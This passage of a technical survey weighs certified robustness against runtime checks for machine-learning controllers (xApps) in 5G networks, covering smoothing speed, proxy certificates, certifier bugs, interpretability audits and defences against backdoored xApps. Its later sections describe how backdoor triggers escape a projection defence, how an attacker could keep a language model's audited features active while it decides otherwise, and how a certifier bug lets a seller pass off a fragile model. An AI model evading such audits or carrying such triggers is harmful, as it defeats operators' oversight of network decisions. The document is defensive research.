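There is some evidence that such checks can work. *Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (2025) reports experiments on a 5G testbed with devices that transmitted too strongly, shifted their timing or sent short bursts without permission. In every scenario, the telemetry streams were clearly and repeatably inconsistent with each other. To pass these checks, an attacker would have to falsify several related values consistently, so the single-feature changes that an L0 budget of one allows may be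 less realistic than they seem.

### Planned changes to the network

Inputs also change without an attack. In *RANPILOT*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to learned models after legal reconfigurations, such as adding a cell or changing the handover policy, radio gain or scheduling rules. Their 5G testbed had two radio units and commercial phones, so it was far smaller than an operator's network.

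After a cell was added, most of the traffic still resembled the training data, but 8% differed strongly from it. On that 8%, a throughput-prediction model was off by more than 10 Mbit/s, and video playback stalled more often. A fault-detection model also flagged normal interference from the new cell as a problem. Retraining on new data took 29 minutes for the throughput model and 20 minutes for the fault-detection model, almost as long as training them from scratch.

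Yu and colleagues propose emulating a planned change beforehand and adapting the models to the emulated data. This shortened the period of poor performance by 85% to 94%. The prepared fault detector was 89% to 98% accurate from the start, compared with 30% to 50% for the old one.

A rule-based set, which lists planned configurations and the data each is likely to produce, describes these changes best. A norm ball has no natural way to include an extra cell, because the extra cell makes the input longer. The 8% figure cannot supply a radius either, because it comes from cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two vectors but not their size, so doubling every value in an input would leave its similarity to the original at the maximum.

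It is also doubtful that the output should stay the same. A new cell may be a better handover target than any of the old ones, and a model that never changed its answer would never select it. Here the operator needs evidence that the model makes acceptable decisions under each planned configuration. Because the operator chooses the date of each change, it has time to collect that evidence.

### Measurements that would settle the choice

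These studies show that each kind of perturbation set has at least one plausible use, but not how often each kind of change occurs. To find out, an operator could start by logging false and faulty telemetry, including who supplied each wrong value, which fields were wrong and how many cells they described. If most incidents corrupt everything from one base station, a cell budget that counts all of that station's cells together would be more suitable. If most incidents combine isolated wrong flags or labels with small signal errors, a joint budget would be more suitable.

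Setting a realistic radius for a norm ball requires knowing the size of ordinary measurement error, which is still missing. Operators could estimate it in decibels by placing several phones side by side and comparing their RSRP reports for every cell in range. The comparison would also show whether a phone's errors are independent across cells or shift all cells by the same amount. If the errors shift together, the certificate could cover a much smaller set.

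Configuration records can show which combinations of band, tilt and barring flag occur. Matching them with telemetry from the following minutes can also show how much a change in one cell affects its neighbours. Planned maintenance is useful for measuring this because the operator knows exactly which cell went out of service and when. A cell budget with a small allowance for the other cells is reasonable if neighbouring loads usually move by two or three percentage points, but not if they move by 30.

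Consistency checks also need to be tested on live traffic. A check that works on a quiet testbed may raise so many false alarms in a busy city that the operator switches it off. The perturbation set would then have to include the inputs that the check was supposed to exclude.

Logs of past faults still won't contain changes that only a deliberate attacker would make. To find them, an operator could give a test team the same permissions as an outside supplier's application and let it alter a copy of the live telemetry that feeds a duplicate of the model. The fields the team changed, and the false values that passed every check, would be the most direct measurement of the set of changes a certificate has to cover.

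## Whether certificates are fast enough and secure enough to rely on

Sceptics of certification raise two problems. A certificate is of little use if it arrives after the phone has moved to another cell, even if the perturbation set is well chosen. Even a timely certificate may not protect the network against an attack outside that set. The speed problem is easier to check.

### How long smoothing takes

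If smoothing uses $n$ noisy copies of an input and the hardware processes $B$ copies at once in time $t$, one certificate takes

$$T = \frac{n}{B}\,t.$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a small handover network processes 1,000 copies in 1 millisecond.

| What the operator certifies for one phone | Model runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A Gaussian radius from 10,000 copies | 10,000 | 10 ms |
| A Gaussian radius from 100,000 copies | 100,000 | 0.1 s |
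| A 4 dB error with any one discrete change | 9.9 million | 9.9 s |
| A 4 dB error with up to two discrete changes | 450 million | 7.5 minutes |

An xApp has between 10 milliseconds and 1 second to act, and the slicing xApp that Soundrarajan and colleagues study acts every 250 milliseconds. A certificate from 100,000 copies can be computed within that interval for one phone. For 50 phones it takes 5 seconds, so the operator would need 20 processors working in parallel. Certifying larger models takes much longer. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites about 110 seconds for one ImageNet photograph on a single graphics card, 440 times the slicing xApp's interval.

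Much of this computation goes into finding the largest possible radius. An operator with a fixed budget only needs to know whether the certificate holds for that budget, which can take far fewer copies. With the discrete noise from the earlier joint-budget example, a certificate against one flipped flag requires more than 87.5% of the votes. At 99.9% confidence, 52 unanimous copies are enough to show this. A certificate against one changed tilt requires 98.75%, which takes about 550 copies if they are unanimous, or around 3,000 if the model's true vote share is 99.5%.

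The number of copies can also vary with the input. Park and colleagues tested a method that uses a small pilot sample to determine how many more copies each input needs. It reduced the average from 10,000 copies to about 2,200–2,400 and changed certified accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) points out that smoothing usually requires changes to the model's training, which rules out certifying off-the-shelf models directly. More hardware does not remove this requirement, and an operator who buys a finished xApp may be unable to retrain it.

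### Predicting the vote in one run

RRISE moves the sampling to the training stage. Park and colleagues first record how 10,000 noisy copies of each training image vote. They then train a second network, the surrogate, to predict those vote shares from the clean image. On separate calibration images, they measure how much the surrogate overestimates the leading share and choose an offset $\delta$ to correct for it. If the surrogate predicts a share $q$ for a new image, the radius is

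$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q - \delta).$$

This takes one model run instead of 10,000. Park and colleagues report certified accuracy within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's on four image datasets. But they measure it at radius zero, where extra noisy copies of the input make little difference. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ordinary smoothing scored 71.0% with 500 copies and 70.9% with 10,000.

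The main results also allow a failure rate of 25%, compared with the 0.1% that Cohen and colleagues used. Stricter rates need larger offsets:

| Dataset | Offset at 25% failure | Offset at 1% failure | Reported certified accuracy | Certified accuracy with the 1% offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.28 | 87.4% | about 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 70.3% | about 55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 33.9% | 0% |
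| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.66 | 27.4% | 0% |

The reported accuracy cannot be right, because it is the same at every failure rate. A predicted share is at most 1, so subtracting an offset above 0.5 always leaves less than a majority, and no image can be certified. The last column follows from the shares and accuracies that Park and colleagues report for images just above the threshold.

The guarantee has a more serious weakness under attack, because it depends on new inputs coming from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, and an attacker's inputs don't. The surrogate is also an ordinary network that runs without added noise, so a small change to its input might change its output even where the smoothed model's output is stable. The method is therefore better suited to estimating robustness on clean data than to deciding whether to accept reports that may be false.

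Park and colleagues tested only Gaussian noise on images. The same calibration could work with random replacement of bands and flags, because all it has to predict is a vote share. But the discrete certificates require very high vote shares. A certificate for one changed tilt would require an offset below 0.0125, and even the 25% failure rate on CIFAR-10 requires an offset of 0.02.

The computation needed to train RRISE matters less. Even counting training, RRISE takes less computation than running 10,000 copies of each input after 50,000 to 100,000 uses, which an xApp that decides every 250 milliseconds would reach in three and a half to seven hours. The operator would have to repeat the training after each model update.

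### Accepting a few false approvals

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) proposes proxy certificates, which account for altered inputs. The method runs the full certificate on a few hundred calibration inputs to find which ones fail. It then adds noise once to each of these inputs and sets a score threshold that very few of the failures exceed. In operation, it uses 50 noisy copies of an input to determine the answer, and approves that answer if one more noisy copy scores above the threshold.

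On ImageNet, the proxy takes 51 model runs, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing. At an L2 radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56% of images, while full smoothing certified 70%. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29% and full smoothing certified 55%. The operator can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve an image. At the smaller radius, this raised the share of approved images to 72%, though some of those approvals were false, and took 829 runs on average.

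The guarantee is an average over inputs. Even if someone attacks every input, at most 5% of the answers should be both changed and approved. For an xApp that makes four decisions a second, that allows up to 12 wrong approvals a minute. They could all occur in one busy cell, because the method does not limit the rate for any particular cell or kind of input. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where such errors are tolerable, for example in monitoring or in deciding when to run the full certificate.

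Proxy certificates do work with discrete inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested them on a news classifier whose attacker inserts word fragments, called tokens:

| Inserted tokens | Certified by full smoothing | Approved by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The loss grows with the budget because a larger budget lets an attack raise the false-approval rate further, so the threshold must keep that rate well below 5% on clean inputs. The permitted rate falls to $5\%/4 = 1.25\%$ for a flipped flag in the handover model, if the noise has a 20% chance of flipping it, and to $5\%/40 = 0.125\%$ for a changed tilt. The calibration rule adds one imaginary failure as a precaution, so the operator would need about 800 calibration inputs before any threshold could meet the 0.125% rate.

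### A valid certificate for a false report

Faster computation does not help an operator who misreads a certificate. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate does not show that the predicted class is correct. It also does not show that the input is genuine, because an attacked input can have a certificate too.

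In the earlier handover example, cell D's true signal is −101 dBm, but an attacker reports −70 dBm. If the smoothed model, with 4 dB of noise, now chooses D in nearly 99% of noisy copies, the false report has a certified radius of about 9 dB. The certificate is valid, but it doesn't cover the true report, which is 31 dB away and may well lead to a different choice.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate protects against an attacker who cannot exceed the certified radius. If attackers can shift the signal by only 9 dB, the true report must lie inside the ball around the false one, so the model gives the same answer for both. The operator needs separate evidence for that limit, since the certificate provides none.

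They also warn that certificates can help attackers, because someone who knows the radius can skip every change inside it and search only farther out. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. In O-RAN, this would mean not storing radii in a database that other applications can read. Keeping the radii secret removes this advantage, but the operator still has to avoid treating a large radius as a sign that a report is genuine.

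### Errors in the certifier

The implementation of a correct theorem can also be faulty. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three exploitable flaws in a certifier by Leino and colleagues.

That certifier avoids sampling by using Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the gap between two outputs can change. If cell A's score leads cell B's by 3 and the gap can shrink by at most 0.5 per decibel, cell A stays ahead for any change below 6 dB. The certifier computes the bounds once, and each later check takes a few multiplications and comparisons, which is fast enough for any xApp. However, the bounds can be loose. The original method also measures changes in L2, so it has the usual difficulties with flags and bands.

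Two of the flaws gave wrong bounds for networks with very small weights, one because of a programming error and the other because of rounding. To demonstrate the programming error, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 handwritten digits were both correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits. The remaining flaw made the certifier certify any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although the smallest change could break such a tie.

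They then wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof about the code itself. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, and a method that always gives a valid upper bound. They acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover some rounding problems.

The weight error is especially relevant to third-party xApps, because a seller could use it to make a fragile model look robust. A certifier for flags, bands and whole cells would have to handle more cases than this one, so there would be more places for such errors.

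### Checking decisions while the network runs

Monitoring an xApp takes far less computation than certifying it. The decision tree that Soundrarajan and colleagues use to check slices can flag traffic that has drifted from a slice's usual pattern, or users with similar traffic who seem to belong to different slices. But at its accuracy of 82% or 91%, checking a user every 250 milliseconds would produce about 43 or 22 mismatches a minute during normal operation, so an alarm would have to depend on a pattern over time. The tree also uses the same measurements as the agent, so it would miss false measurements that fit the user's real slice.

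In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) check whether a model reaches its decision for the right reason. They turn 3GPP rules into short programs, including one that tests the A3 condition for handover, which requires a neighbour's signal to exceed the serving cell's by a set margin. They then search a language model for internal features that become active when the condition holds. During operation, an audit would check that these features are active and that the decision follows the rule. If either check fails, the audit could block the decision and let the network use its standard handover logic.

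In the case study, removing 58 handover features lowered the model's accuracy on handover questions from 96% to 0% and on other questions by 8.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of random features changed either accuracy by less than two points. This is good evidence that the model relies on those handover features. But the method works only for language models, and this one answered 59% of all test questions correctly. Jiang and colleagues have not measured how much delay blocking decisions causes on a real platform.

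The audit also evaluates the 3GPP rule on the reported signal. If an attacker raises a distant cell's RSRP, the A3 condition holds in the false report, the right features become active and the audit passes the handover. Jiang and colleagues also note that an attacker who knows the features can keep them active while the model's decision depends on something else.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different threat, that a dishonest supplier sells an xApp with a backdoor. Such an xApp behaves normally until a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears in the telemetry. The defence removes unusual patterns before the xApp reads the data. Each input contains 160 numbers, from eight indicators over 20 time steps. The defence finds the 20 directions in which normal data varies most, projects each new input onto them and discards the rest.

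If $P$ is this projection, $s$ the normal input measured from its average, and $\Delta$ the trigger, then

$$P(s + \Delta) = P(s) + P(\Delta).$$

The trigger disappears exactly when $P(\Delta) = 0$, so it must lie entirely outside normal variation. When Uddin and colleagues built triggers that met this condition, the defence restored 100% of the lost performance for four kinds of backdoor. This confirms the algebra, but a real attacker would not have to respect the condition. They also tested triggers that lower the bitrate and alter other indicators in more natural ways:

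| Backdoor | Share of the trigger's size outside normal variation | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% |

For the last three, an alarm based on the discarded part of the input did little better than guessing. An autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct normal data, recovered 95% to 100% for all four. This result is promising, but the triggers were not designed to defeat the autoencoder.

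The projection needs about 6,400 multiplications per decision, so speed should not be an obstacle, though Uddin and colleagues have not yet run it on a live controller. It treats all its inputs as continuous, so it may turn the modulation index into a fraction that no base station would report. If it were applied to one-hot bands, it could produce the same impossible mixtures as a norm ball.

### Dividing the work

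An operator who certifies a model before deployment has hours to do it instead of milliseconds. For the seven-cell handover model, the operator could use that time to prove properties for whole ranges of reports, such as "if A leads every other open cell by at least 10 dB, the model chooses an acceptable cell". In operation, the system would only need to check, without sampling, whether the current report falls inside a proved range. It could send any other report to the standard handover logic.

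Such proofs can also reveal some backdoors. If a trigger lies inside the perturbation set around a report, that report cannot have a sound certificate unless the triggered decision is also acceptable. A trigger outside the set could go unnoticed, even if every clean test input has a valid certificate.

Checks during operation can then help enforce the proof's assumptions. Suppose a certificate covers errors of up to 6 dB and the network rejects any RSRP value more than 6 dB from an independent estimate. If the estimate is sound, an attacker must either trigger the check or stay within the certified range. Comparing each report only with the previous one would be weaker, because an attacker could raise D's signal by 31 dB in six steps without any step exceeding the limit. A detector with high average accuracy, such as MARRS, does not provide the same assurance, because nobody has proved which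 false reports it will always catch.

A fair comparison would run certificates and runtime checks on the same xApp, with the same telemetry and processor, and test both against attackers who know how the defence works. It should measure how long the slowest decisions take with every phone connected, because an average can hide missed deadlines. It should also count the retraining and recertification needed after each update.

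Researchers should also count how often each defence falls back on the standard logic. A system that does so 90% of the time may be very safe, but the operator gets little benefit from the learned model. Reporting each cell's dropped calls, overload and data rates under attack would show the remaining harm.
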